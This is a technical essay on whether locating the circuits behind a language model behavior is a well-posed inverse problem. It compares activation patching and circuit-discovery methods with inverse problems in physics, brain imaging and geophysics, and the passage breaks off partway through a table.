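# Is locating the components behind a model behavior a well-posed inverse problem?

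## What it means to locate a behavior in a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how neural networks compute their outputs by examining and altering the networks' internal parts. They often make localization claims, which are claims that a particular set of parts, called a circuit, is responsible for something a model does, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Finding a circuit means inferring causes from measured effects, so localization is an inverse problem. An inverse problem is well-posed if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and it changes only slightly when the data change slightly.

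### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. This running vector is the residual stream. Attention heads move information into it from other positions, and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at a single position. Neither kind of component overwrites the stream. Each reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

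$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k) \right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the input text, $h_{k-1}$ is the stream entering layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the stream after that layer's attention heads add their outputs. The formula leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step that is close to linear.

Since the stream is a sum, each component's input is the sum of separate contributions from earlier components. Researchers draw an edge from each contributor to each reader, and the result is the model's computation graph. The graph is dense because every head has an edge from every component in every earlier layer. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and the field's usual test model, has only 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of its graph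 that has about 32,500 edges, with three separate inputs for each head. A circuit is a subset of this graph. Each edge is either in or out, so there are around 2 to the power of 32,500 candidates.

The investigator decides what counts as a component, which could be a whole attention head, a single neuron, or a learned feature (a direction in activation space that corresponds to some concept). In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) accordingly use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers much of the model's performance on a task, and they accept that the circuit they find will depend partly on the method.

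### A behavior is a set of prompts and a metric

The claim "the model can identify indirect objects" is too loose to test, so researchers fix a set of prompts and a number to compute from the model's output. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

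Their main metric was the logit difference. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of the right name over the wrong one by about 2.7. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one on a typical prompt. The model ranked the right name higher in 99.3% of them.

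The choice of metric affects which components look important. The logit difference cancels out anything that raises both names' logits equally, so it does not detect the components that determine that a name should come next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this metric partly for that reason and partly because contributions to it roughly add up across components. They also warn that an intervention that merely damages a model can lower the score of a wrong answer the model had favored, which looks like an improvement. Accuracy can miss a component that contributes a good deal but never changes an answer from wrong to right.

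### Patching one prompt

The basic experiment is activation patching, which involves copying a component's activation from one run of the model into another and measuring the change in output. The procedure in *PatchLens* (2026), a paper that adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, requires two prompts and three runs. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the tutorial for the widely used TransformerLens software library, includes a worked example using GPT-2 small.

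1. The clean run uses a sentence that opens with John and Mary going to the store and breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "John", and the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary" is 4.276. The software saves every internal activation.
2. The corrupted run uses the same sentence with "John gave" in place of "Mary gave". The right answer is now "Mary", and the same subtraction yields −2.738.
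3. The patched run uses the corrupted sentence again, but at one chosen place the software overwrites the activation with its saved clean value. The rest of the network then computes as usual.

The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{\text{patched} + 2.738}{7.014}$$

Suppose one patch raised the logit difference to 2.0. Its score would be 4.738 / 7.014, or 0.68. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery, though scores below 0 and above 1 also occur.

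Researchers repeat this for every layer and position. In this example, the decisive information sits at the second mention of a name until heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the final token, where the model makes its prediction. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* applies the same method to eight prompts and to individual heads, and only a small number of the 144 heads matter much.

That tidiness comes partly from the choice of prompts. The two sentences differ in one word, so the experiment can detect only components that respond to that word. Nanda observes in *Attribution Patching* that the first two names in a nearly identical pair stay in the same places, so the experiment cannot separate a signal about a name's position from a signal about the name itself. An experiment that swapped their order or added a third name would trace something else.

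The direction of copying matters too. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run, as above, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda give a toy example in which the two tests disagree. Suppose component C produces the answer if it receives a signal from either A or B. Corrupting only one of them has no effect, because the other still supplies the signal, so someone who tested only for necessity, one component at a time, would conclude that neither matters. Yet restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. If C instead needs both signals, only the necessity test finds A and B.

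Restoring a component's clean activation can restore the behavior without showing that the component is sufficient by itself. A late component's clean activation already includes the results of upstream computation, so the test doesn't show that the upstream components are unnecessary. A whole circuit is sufficient only if it preserves the behavior with everything else switched off.

### What "switched off" means

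Ablation means switching a component off, and there are three common methods. Zero ablation replaces the component's activation with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs. Resampling ablation replaces it with its value on a different input, which makes this method a form of patching.

Wang and colleagues first replaced activations with zeros and got noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on an activation's average as a constant. They switched to averages over sentences that keep the prompt's grammar but use three unrelated names instead of repeating one. This choice is reasonable, but it helps the circuit because the ablated parts still supply a constant background. Chen and colleagues note that circuits that pass under patched or averaged activations typically fail when everything outside them is set to zero. A circuit that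 passes this harsher test is a standalone circuit, which they call a sheaf.

Once an ablation method is chosen, one can define a circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's behavior on the chosen inputs. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap $|F(M) - F(C)|$, where $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit with everything else ablated. A smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. To test necessity, one ablates the circuit, leaves the rest of the model running, and checks whether the behavior disappears. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behavior.

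A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on which edges the evaluation keeps. Some evaluations keep only the edges that the discovery method selected. Others keep every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, which includes many edges the method did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the second practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

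### How discovery methods choose a circuit

Nobody can test every subset of 32,500 edges, so the automated methods take shortcuts.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) prunes edges one at a time, starting at the output and working backward. It replaces what each edge carries with a corrupted value and deletes the edge if the metric changes by less than a preset threshold. Each test requires a run of the model, and the result depends on both the threshold and the order of testing. In the toy example above, where A and B can each supply the signal, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first, because the other still carries the signal, and then keeps the second.

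Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all these effects at once. It treats the metric as a straight-line function of each edge's activation, so the estimated effect of an edge $e$ is

$$s_e \approx \frac{\partial M}{\partial h_e} \cdot \left( h_e^{\text{clean}} - h_e^{\text{corrupt}} \right)$$

This is the slope of the metric $M$ with respect to the edge's activation $h_e$, times the difference between the clean and corrupted activations. Two forward runs and one backward pass (the step that computes slopes) are enough to score the whole graph, and in the simplest version the investigator then keeps the edges with the highest scores. Nanda, who described the same approximation for components, found it decent for small pieces such as a head's output and bad for large ones such as the entire residual stream. The approximation also considers each change with everything else held fixed,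 so it is a poor guide to how parts interact. EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the slope over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs instead of using a single point. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a variant of EAP-IG has the best average score on the MIB benchmark for discovery methods.

Edge Pruning and DiscoGP turn the search into a training problem. The model's weights stay frozen, and each edge gets a mask, a switch that gradient descent turns on or off. The training objective rewards preserving the behavior and penalizes the number of edges left on. A switched-off edge carries a corrupted or average activation in Edge Pruning and zero in DiscoGP, which therefore looks for standalone circuits. DiscoGP also adds random noise to the switches during training, which helps gradient descent handle an on-or-off choice. Barez and colleagues say that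 mask-learning methods find sparser circuits than the alternatives, but that the training introduces randomness and sensitivity to settings such as the learning rate.

### The 2022 circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues published their IOI circuit before all of this automation, and it is still the model for localization claims. They worked backward from the output by hand, using path patching, which changes what one component sends to another while leaving its other connections alone. The circuit they found has 26 attention heads in seven classes and includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

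In this account, early heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Duplicate Token Heads do this directly, while Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads do it together. S-Inhibition Heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name so that they copy the other one. Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely, for reasons that remain speculative. Wang and colleagues found the seventh class, the Backup Name Mover Heads, only when they checked whether they had missed any heads.

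The circuit did well on faithfulness. Its gap from the full model was 0.46 out of 3.56, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, as the account claims, then repeating both names should confuse it. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt raised the rate of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of the other name did not raise it. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have made this prediction without the circuit, but it was still correct.

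In the same paper, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these heads to the circuit as backups. To explain why backups matter, they describe a model with two identical, separate circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Either circuit alone would be perfectly faithful but incomplete, because it leaves out the other.

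They therefore proposed a further test, completeness: removing any set of heads from the circuit should do about as much damage as removing it from the full model. Their circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a class at a time, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than that of the published 26-head circuit, so faithfulness alone gave no reason to prefer the published one. The published circuit did better on the random and class-by-class removals, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the worst-case search.

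### Comparing two circuits

When two searches return different circuits, the usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, also called intersection-over-union (IoU). It is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number of edges in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 14 have 20 + 20 − 14 = 26 distinct edges between them, so the index is 14/26, or 0.54, even though each circuit shares 70% of its edges with the other. Differences in size also lower the index. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 20-edge one scores only 0.5, although the two do not conflict. The index counts only edges, so a low value does not by itself show that two circuits compute different things.

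Researchers often write of "the IOI circuit", a phrase that, as Bayat Makou and colleagues point out, assumes each model and task has a single stable circuit to discover. But Chen and colleagues report two standalone circuits for IOI in GPT-2 that both have perfect accuracy and barely overlap (Jaccard index 0.041). This leaves open whether "the circuit" refers to one thing in the network or only to whichever of many acceptable subsets a particular search returned.

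## When an inverse problem has one stable solution

Different causes can have the same measured effects, as when two different circuits reproduce the same behavior. Mathematicians have studied this problem for more than a century, mostly in physics. They have worked out when measurements determine a cause and what an investigator can still report when they don't.

A forward problem goes from causes to effects, such as computing a planet's gravity at any point outside it from the distribution of mass inside. The inverse problem goes from the gravity back to the mass. Almasy (2009) notes in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics* that the labels are partly arbitrary, since each problem is the inverse of the other and people tend to call the one they studied first the forward one. But the inverse problem often lacks the single stable answer that the forward problem tends to have.

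Both problems involve the same equation:

$$A(x) = b$$

Here $x$ is the cause, $b$ is the measurement, and $A$ is the forward map, the rule that turns causes into measurements. The investigator knows $A$ and $b$ and wants $x$. In the simplest cases $A$ is a matrix, so the equation is a system of linear equations.

### Hadamard's three conditions

Jacques Hadamard introduced well-posed problems in 1902. Such a problem meets three conditions, which *Notes on unique continuation properties for Partial Differential Equations* (2023) states in terms of the equation above. Existence means that every possible measurement $b$ has at least one solution. Uniqueness means that $A(x_1) = A(x_2)$ only if $x_1 = x_2$. Stability means that the error in $x$ shrinks to zero as the error in $b$ does.

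A problem that fails any of these is ill-posed. According to *Methodology of Syntheses of Knowledge*, a paper on ill-posed problems in mathematical modeling, Hadamard's own definition contained only the first two. In *Four Lectures on Mathematics*, Hadamard (1915) called a problem "correctly set" if it has one and only one solution, by analogy with algebra problems that have as many equations as unknowns. He clearly cared about the third as well, since he argued in the same lecture that calculations whose results change completely after an infinitesimal error "can have no meaning in their applications".

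His standard example uses Laplace's equation, which describes the steady voltage in a uniform conductor, among other things. Suppose someone knows the voltage along one edge of a conducting sheet, and also how steeply it changes there, and wants the voltage further in. If both are zero at the edge, the voltage is zero everywhere. Now add a tiny ripple to the slope, equal to $\sin(nx)/n$ at position $x$ along the edge. At a distance $y$ from the edge, the voltage becomes

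$$u(x, y) = \frac{\sin(nx)\,\sinh(ny)}{n^2}$$

With $n = 100$, the ripple never exceeds 0.01, but the voltage at a distance of 1 reaches about $10^{39}$. Increasing $n$ makes the ripple smaller and that voltage larger. Researchers face this type of problem when they reconstruct voltages on the surface of the heart from electrodes on the chest. The solution is unique but useless without further assumptions, because noise in the electrode readings can cause arbitrarily large errors.

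Existence is usually the easiest condition to restore. If two readings of the same quantity are 3 and 3.1, no single value fits both, so the investigator uses the closest fit, 3.05. Almasy says one can often force existence and uniqueness by enlarging or shrinking the set of permitted solutions, but restoring stability takes extra information about the solution, such as how smooth it is.

### Electrical sources inside the brain

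In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp record voltages produced by currents in the brain. Neurologists want to infer the currents from the voltages, for instance to find where a seizure starts. The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz identified the basic obstacle in 1853 while analyzing experiments on electricity in animal tissue.

Helmholtz's *Ueber einige Gesetze der Vertheilung elektrischer Ströme in körperlichen Leitern* starts with an isolated conductor whose internal electrical sources produce a voltage at every point on its surface. It then adds a layer of sources to the surface, each equal and opposite to the voltage at that point. The layer cancels the effect of the internal sources on anything that touches the conductor, so an attached wire carries no current. Because electrical effects add up, the layer on its own must have exactly the opposite effect from the internal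 sources. A layer with the opposite sign therefore produces the same currents in the wire as the internal sources do.

Therefore, no instrument attached to the surface can distinguish the internal sources from a suitable layer on the surface. Helmholtz added that infinitely many internal arrangements correspond to the same layer and share only the surface voltages they produce.

Modern EEG researchers write the problem as a matrix equation. In *From EEG Source Localization to Brain Network Analysis*, a review of the field, it is

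$$V = LJ + \varepsilon$$

where $V$ holds the scalp voltages, $J$ the unknown currents, and $\varepsilon$ the noise and modeling error. The matrix $L$, called the leadfield, describes how strongly each possible source affects each electrode, given the shape of the head and the conductivity of its tissues. There are far more candidate sources than electrodes. More electrodes help up to a point, but *Personalized tDCS for Focal Epilepsy*, a review of brain stimulation for epilepsy, reports that the differences become negligible above about 128.

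### The null space

The smallest example of non-uniqueness has two unknowns and one measurement:

$$x_1 + x_2 = 3$$

The pairs (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1.5, 1.5) all fit perfectly, as does (100, −97). To get from one solution to another, one adds some amount to $x_1$ and subtracts the same amount from $x_2$. Changes of this kind, the multiples of (1, −1), have no effect on the measurement. They form the null space of the measurement, which is the set of all $h$ for which

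$$Ah = 0$$

If $x$ is a solution, so is $x + h$ for every $h$ in the null space, and in a linear problem every solution has this form. The solution is unique only if the null space contains nothing but zero.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) images brain activity by measuring the magnetic field outside the head. If the head were a perfectly symmetric sphere, a small current pointing straight toward or away from its center would produce no magnetic field outside. *A minimum assumption approach to MEG sensor array design* calls this a silent current, and no arrangement of MEG sensors can detect it. Adding any number of silent currents to a proposed map of brain activity would not change how well the map fits the MEG data.

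The size of the null space also depends on how finely the investigator divides the unknown. Tomography reconstructs the inside of an object from beams that pass through it, by laying a grid over the object and estimating one value per cell. *Quantifying the spatial resolution of the maximum a posteriori estimate* (2020) points out that, with a fixed set of beams, any such problem can lose its unique solution if the grid is fine enough. The measurements then contain too little information to determine the value of every cell.

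To get a single answer, the investigator needs a rule for choosing among the solutions. A common rule is to take the solution with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squares. For $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ that is (1.5, 1.5), whose sum of squares is 4.5, compared with 9 for (3, 0) and (0, 3). Another rule, sparsity, is to take the solution with the fewest nonzero entries, which rules out (1.5, 1.5) and leaves a tie between (3, 0) and (0, 3). The measurement gives only the sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it doesn't support one rule over the other, and an investigator who reports (1.5, 1.5) is assuming the individual values.

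### Small errors and large changes

Suppose a second measurement becomes available:

$$x_1 + 1.01\,x_2 = 3.01$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $0.01\,x_2 = 0.01$, so the only solution is (2, 1). If the second reading had been 3.02, a change of about a third of a percent, the only solution would have been (1, 2).

The two measurements are nearly the same. Both give a good estimate of the sum of the unknowns, but the difference between the unknowns affects the readings only through the extra 0.01. Recovering $x_2$ requires multiplying the gap between the readings by 100, which also multiplies the noise by 100.

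The condition number measures this sensitivity as the largest factor by which a relative error in the data can grow in the solution. For these two equations it is about 402. They still meet Hadamard's third condition, because the absolute error in the solution is never more than about 200 times the absolute error in the data. Such a problem is ill-conditioned rather than ill-posed, though the distinction matters little to an investigator whose readings are accurate to two decimal places.

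Large problems behave the same way. The survey *Computational methods for large-scale inverse problems* (2021) shows a blurred photograph and a tomography scan reconstructed by directly inverting the equations. Noise swamps both images, although the forward maps are well understood.

### Tikhonov regularization

The usual remedy is regularization, which replaces the original problem with a nearby one that includes extra information about the solution. The best-known version, named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, minimizes the misfit to the data plus a penalty on the size of the solution:

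$$\min_x \; \|Ax - b\|^2 + \lambda \|x\|^2$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The minimum has an explicit formula:

$$x_\lambda = (A^T A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^T b$$

where $A^T$ is the transpose of $A$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the readings 3 and 3.01 give (1.493, 1.498), and the readings 3 and 3.02 give (1.493, 1.502). To two decimal places both are (1.49, 1.50). The instability has gone. If the truth is (2, 1), however, both answers are wrong by about 0.7, even though they reproduce the readings to within about 0.02.

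This happens because the penalty affects some combinations of the unknowns much more than others. The formula keeps about 99.8% of what the data indicate about (roughly) the sum of the two unknowns, but only about 0.2% of what they indicate about the difference. Dropping the second measurement and applying the same formula to $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ gives (1.493, 1.493). So the penalty makes the two values nearly equal, and the second measurement has almost no influence.

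Statisticians call this the trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the average error over many repetitions of the experiment, and variance is the scatter from one repetition to the next. The table is for a true solution of (2, 1) and an independent random error of typical size 0.01 in each reading.

| Weight λ | Bias | Typical scatter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.03 | 1.9 |
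| 0.0001 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.007 |

No weight brings the combined error much below 0.7. The last row is the most likely to mislead, because an investigator who repeated the experiment would get nearly the same answer every time and might take the agreement as evidence that the answer was right.

The weight should also depend on the noise. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.01, even perfect readings give (1.49, 1.50). Leonov and Lukyanenko (2026), in *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?*, define a regularizing algorithm as one whose worst-case error shrinks to zero as the error in the data does. They cite Bakushinsky's veto, a theorem that no method can achieve this for a genuinely ill-posed problem unless it explicitly uses the size of the data error. A method that ignores the noise level can work only for well-posed problems and for those they call conditionally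 well-posed, whose solutions are stable within some restricted set.

### When sparsity guarantees a unique answer

Sparse solutions can form such a set. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives conditions under which preferring sparse solutions gives the right answer. These conditions concern the measurement matrix $A$ and assume the true $x$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries.

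The basic condition for uniqueness is that every set of $2k$ columns of $A$ is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a combination of the others. If two different solutions each had at most $k$ nonzero entries, their difference would have at most $2k$ and lie in the null space of $A$. Some set of $2k$ columns would then be dependent, which the condition rules out.

The single measurement $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ fails this test even for $k = 1$, since its two columns are identical, and this is why the sparsity rule ended in a tie. A different pair of measurements passes it with three unknowns:

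$$x_1 + x_3 = 3, \qquad x_2 + x_3 = 3$$

Infinitely many triples fit, including (1, 1, 2) and (3, 3, 0), but only (0, 0, 3) has a single nonzero entry. Choosing the triple with the smallest norm would give (1, 1, 2) instead.

Searching all sparse candidates is impractical for large problems, so people usually minimize the sum of the absolute values of the entries instead. This shortcut needs a stronger condition. For every nonzero $h$ in the null space, any $k$ entries of $h$ must have a smaller total absolute value than the remaining entries. Here the null space consists of multiples of (1, 1, −1), and each entry is smaller in absolute value than the other two together, so the shortcut also finds (0, 0, 3). For $x_1 + x_2 = 3$, the shortcut rules out fewer solutions than counting nonzero entries does, because every point on the segment between (3, 0) and (0, 3) has the smallest possible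 total, 3.

Noise calls for something stronger still. The restricted isometry property requires that $A$ roughly preserve the length of every vector with at most $2k$ nonzero entries:

$$(1 - \delta)\|x\|^2 \le \|Ax\|^2 \le (1 + \delta)\|x\|^2$$

If $\delta$ is below about 0.41, minimizing the sum of absolute values recovers every $k$-sparse solution exactly from perfect data, and with an error proportional to the noise from noisy data. The nearly identical measurements from the instability example are far from meeting this condition. Their two columns are independent, but the sparse candidates (3, 0) and (0, 3) give readings that differ by only 0.03. Matrices with random entries usually meet the condition if they have enough rows, so designers of scanners and sensors build randomness into their measurements.

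All of these guarantees depend on the true solution being sparse. If the true triple were (3, 3, 0), the sparsity rule would still return (0, 0, 3). Every entry would be wrong, but the result would fit the data perfectly, so no one could detect the error from the data.

Brain imaging gives a realistic example of this failure. Albanese and Monk, in *The Inverse Source Problem for Maxwell's Equations*, prove that surface measurements do not determine a current spread through a volume, but that the answer may become unique if the sources are assumed, for instance, to be dipoles (tiny currents at single points). Researchers have often judged localization methods by how well they find one such source. Grave de Peralta, Hauk and Gonzalez (2009), in *The Neuroelectromagnetic Inverse Problem and the Zero Dipole Localization Error*, built a method that locates any single source perfectly and showed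 that it produces spurious sources when several are active at once, so its accuracy on single sources was little evidence of how well it would work on a brain.

### Reporting averages the data determine

In the late 1960s, the geophysicists George Backus and Freeman Gilbert asked which averages of the Earth's density profile their data determine, instead of choosing one profile. Backus and Gilbert (1970) describe the data as single numbers about the whole Earth, such as its mass, its moment of inertia and the frequencies at which it vibrates. A finite list of such numbers cannot fix the density at every depth.

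The three-unknown example shows how this works. Suppose the investigator wants $x_3$. Any quantity that the two measurements determine must be a combination of them:

$$a_1(x_1 + x_3) + a_2(x_2 + x_3) = a_1 x_1 + a_2 x_2 + (a_1 + a_2)\,x_3$$

For this to be an average, the weights on the unknowns must add up to 1, so $a_1 + a_2 = 0.5$. Then $x_3$ always gets exactly half of the weight, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ share the rest. Splitting the rest evenly gives weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and an average of 1.5, which is the same for (0, 0, 3), (1, 1, 2) and (3, 3, 0). The investigator would then report 1.5 together with the three weights, which Backus and Gilbert's successors call the averaging kernel or resolving kernel. The kernel shows how much of the estimate comes from places other than the target.

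In real problems the investigator also has to limit the noise. Lecture notes from UC San Diego derive the weights by minimizing a combination of the kernel's spread around the target and the variance of the estimate. With $M$ as the matrix for that combination and $u$ as the vector that makes the kernel's weights add up to 1, the solution is

$$a = \frac{M^{-1}u}{u \cdot M^{-1}u}$$

The two nearly identical measurements show the trade-off between sharpness and stability. A kernel concentrated entirely on $x_2$ estimates it as 100 times the gap between the readings, but an error of 0.01 in each reading then becomes a typical error of 1.4 in the estimate. Half of the first reading gives the average of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as 1.5, with a typical error of 0.005. *Source Reconstruction as an Inverse Problem* adds that investigators can calculate this trade-off before collecting any data, because it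 depends on the forward map and the noise, not on the readings.

*Emerging Directions in Geophysical Inversion* (2021) credits the approach with an "inherent honesty" about what the data can and cannot constrain, but also describes its drawbacks. A collection of averages is not a model of the Earth, so one usually can't use it to run further simulations, and each average can be interpreted only together with its kernel. Averages can also hide detail. The 1.5 above does not determine whether $x_3$ is 0 or 3, and with few measurements the kernel may be too broad to be very useful. Geophysicists still use the method. Mag, Zaroli and Koelemeijer (2025) recommend it for imaging the Earth's interior with seismic waves, because regularized images are harder to interpret and Backus–Gilbert methods yield properties of the true Earth.

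### Noise and missing information

An uncertain answer can have two different causes. One is noise, whose effect shrinks with more data of the same kind. In the ill-conditioned example, with an error of 0.01 per reading, the estimate of $x_2$ has a typical error of 1.4. Averaging 200 repetitions of each reading reduces this to 0.1, which is enough to tell (2, 1) from (1, 2).

The other cause is non-identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data from the permitted measurements would determine it uniquely. If the only permitted measurement is $x_1 + x_2$, the sum is identifiable but the individual values are not. Repeating the measurement a million times would fix the sum very precisely but would not distinguish (3, 0) from (0, 3).

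Even perfect measurements of gravity at every point outside a body do not determine the density inside it. A solid ball and a hollow shell of the same size and total mass have identical gravity outside, a result that goes back to Newton. *On the Gravitational Inverse Problem* (Yurtsever, Marzban and Meilă, 2010) describes the entire null space and gives a geometric reason for it. The gravity on one enclosing sphere determines the gravity everywhere outside that sphere, so perfect data amount to a function of two variables, while density inside the body is a function of three. Requiring the density to be positive does not make the answer unique. Gravity does determine the body's shape if the density at each distance from the center is known, the body has no holes, and any line through the center of mass crosses the surface exactly twice, though the detailed proof covers only bodies close to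 a sphere. *Level-set physics-informed neural networks for domain inverse problems of gravimetry* (2026) likewise takes the density contrast as known and solves only for the region that the anomalous mass occupies.

Only an added assumption or a different kind of measurement can resolve non-identifiability. Even a rough measurement of $x_1 - x_2$ would do more to distinguish (3, 0) from (0, 3) than any number of further measurements of $x_1 + x_2$. Similarly, an EEG can detect the current that no MEG sensor can, because that current produces a voltage on the scalp.

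A regularized method returns a stable answer whether the problem is noise or measurements that can't determine the solution, so the two causes are easy to confuse. Collecting more data of the same kind is a partial check. If the range of solutions that fit keeps narrowing toward a point, the problem was noise. If it stops narrowing while very different solutions still fit equally well, the measurements can't determine which one is correct.

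## Circuit localization written as an inverse problem

An EEG researcher has to infer currents inside the skull from electrodes outside it, whereas someone studying a language model has every weight and can read or overwrite any activation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical errors in the field, describes this access as an advantage over other sciences. Once the investigator has fixed a prompt, a metric and a replacement value, they can measure the effect of ablating one head rather than infer it, by running the model with and without the ablation and subtracting one metric value from the other.

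Ambiguity arises when the investigator uses such effects to infer which components are responsible. The effects of single components may not add up to the effects of groups, and nobody can test every group, since GPT-2 small's 144 heads alone have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Even results for every group might not identify a unique one as responsible, as an example with two heads will show.

The unknown in this step can be either a list of effects, with one number per component, or a subset of the computation graph. The same network can have a unique answer under one formulation and several under the other.

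### A list of effects as the unknown

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, writes the measurement of component effects in the form used for scanners:

$$y = Ax + w$$

Here $x$ holds the effect of each component on the output metric. Each row of $A$ lists how strongly one intervention changes each component. The vector $y$ holds the measured changes in the metric, and $w$ is the difference between $y$ and the linear prediction $Ax$.

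Familiar methods correspond to different choices of $A$. Patching one component at a time makes $A$ the identity matrix, so each measurement gives one effect directly. Attribution patching uses gradients and gets all of $x$ from a single backward pass, if "effect" means the response to a vanishingly small change. Changing several components together gives a weighted sum of their effects. An intervention on heads 2 and 5 measures $a_2x_2 + a_5x_5$ plus error, and separating the two effects takes further interventions with different weights. If every intervention changes both heads by the same amount, their columns in $A$ are identical and no algorithm can separate their effects, just as $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ does not determine $x_1$ and $x_2$.

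Measuring sums can take fewer runs of the model than measuring each effect separately. Erramilli trained a small transformer on synthetic sequences and divided it into 32 components, one for each combination of layer and token position. Four of them accounted for 98.4% of the sum of squared effects. A sparse-recovery method estimated all 32 effects from 12 group interventions, and its estimates correlated at 0.989 with the effects measured by patching each component separately. A method that did not assume sparsity needed 32 interventions to do about as well. This reduction depends on the list of effects being nearly sparse and the effects being nearly additive.

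### Three sources of error

A transformer is not linear, so the equation needs a justification, which Erramilli gives in a lemma. Let $f_c(h)$ be the value of the metric when the model continues from activation $h$ on prompt $c$. The columns of $D_c$ are the directions in which the intervention pushes each component, $a$ lists how strongly it pushes along each one, and $\varepsilon$ sets the overall size of the push. The push moves the original activation $h_c$ to $h_c^{\text{new}} = h_c + \varepsilon D_c a$. With $\mathbb{E}_c$ standing for the average over prompts, the measurement is the average change in the metric per unit of push:

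$$y(a) = \mathbb{E}_c\left[\frac{f_c(h_c^{\text{new}}) - f_c(h_c)}{\varepsilon}\right]$$

Taylor's theorem splits this change into a part due to the slope of $f_c$ and a part due to its curvature. After averaging over prompts, the slope part is exactly $a^T x$, where $x_i$ is the metric's average slope in component $i$'s direction. Everything else goes into $w$, which has a limit:

$$|w| \le \frac{L}{2}\,\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_c\|D_c a\|^2 + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} + \nu$$

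The first term is curvature error. $L$ limits how sharply the metric can curve, and a straight line approximates the metric less well as the push gets larger. In the second term, $\tau$ is error in the raw change, for example from limited numerical precision, and dividing by a small $\varepsilon$ magnifies it. The third term, $\nu$, is the remaining sampling error from a limited number of prompts.

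Suppose $L = 2$, $\tau = 0.0001$ and $\|D_c a\| = 1$. The first two terms are then $\varepsilon$ and $0.0001/\varepsilon$. They add up to 0.02 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, but to about 0.1 when $\varepsilon$ is ten times larger or ten times smaller. Very small interventions therefore don't avoid the error. Most circuit studies use full ablation, which is a large intervention, so curvature is the main concern for them.

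The first term also contains $a$, the intervention itself, so the curvature error depends on which interventions the investigator picks, unlike the noise in a textbook linear problem. Pushing ten heads instead of one, with equal strength and in orthogonal directions, multiplies $\|D_c a\|^2$, and therefore the upper bound on curvature error, by ten. A design that separates the components better can therefore also produce larger errors. The guarantees of compressed sensing still apply if the total error is small, but the investigator has to check this for the interventions actually used. Erramilli checks it by predicting the results of interventions left out of the fit.

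### Two heads that can replace each other

Suppose heads $a$ and $b$ each suffice for a behavior. Removing either one alone leaves performance unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 1. The table compares these drops with the best additive fit, which gives each head a fixed effect and sums the effects of the removed heads.

| Heads removed | Actual cost | Additive fit | Actual minus fit |
|---|---|---|---|
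| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
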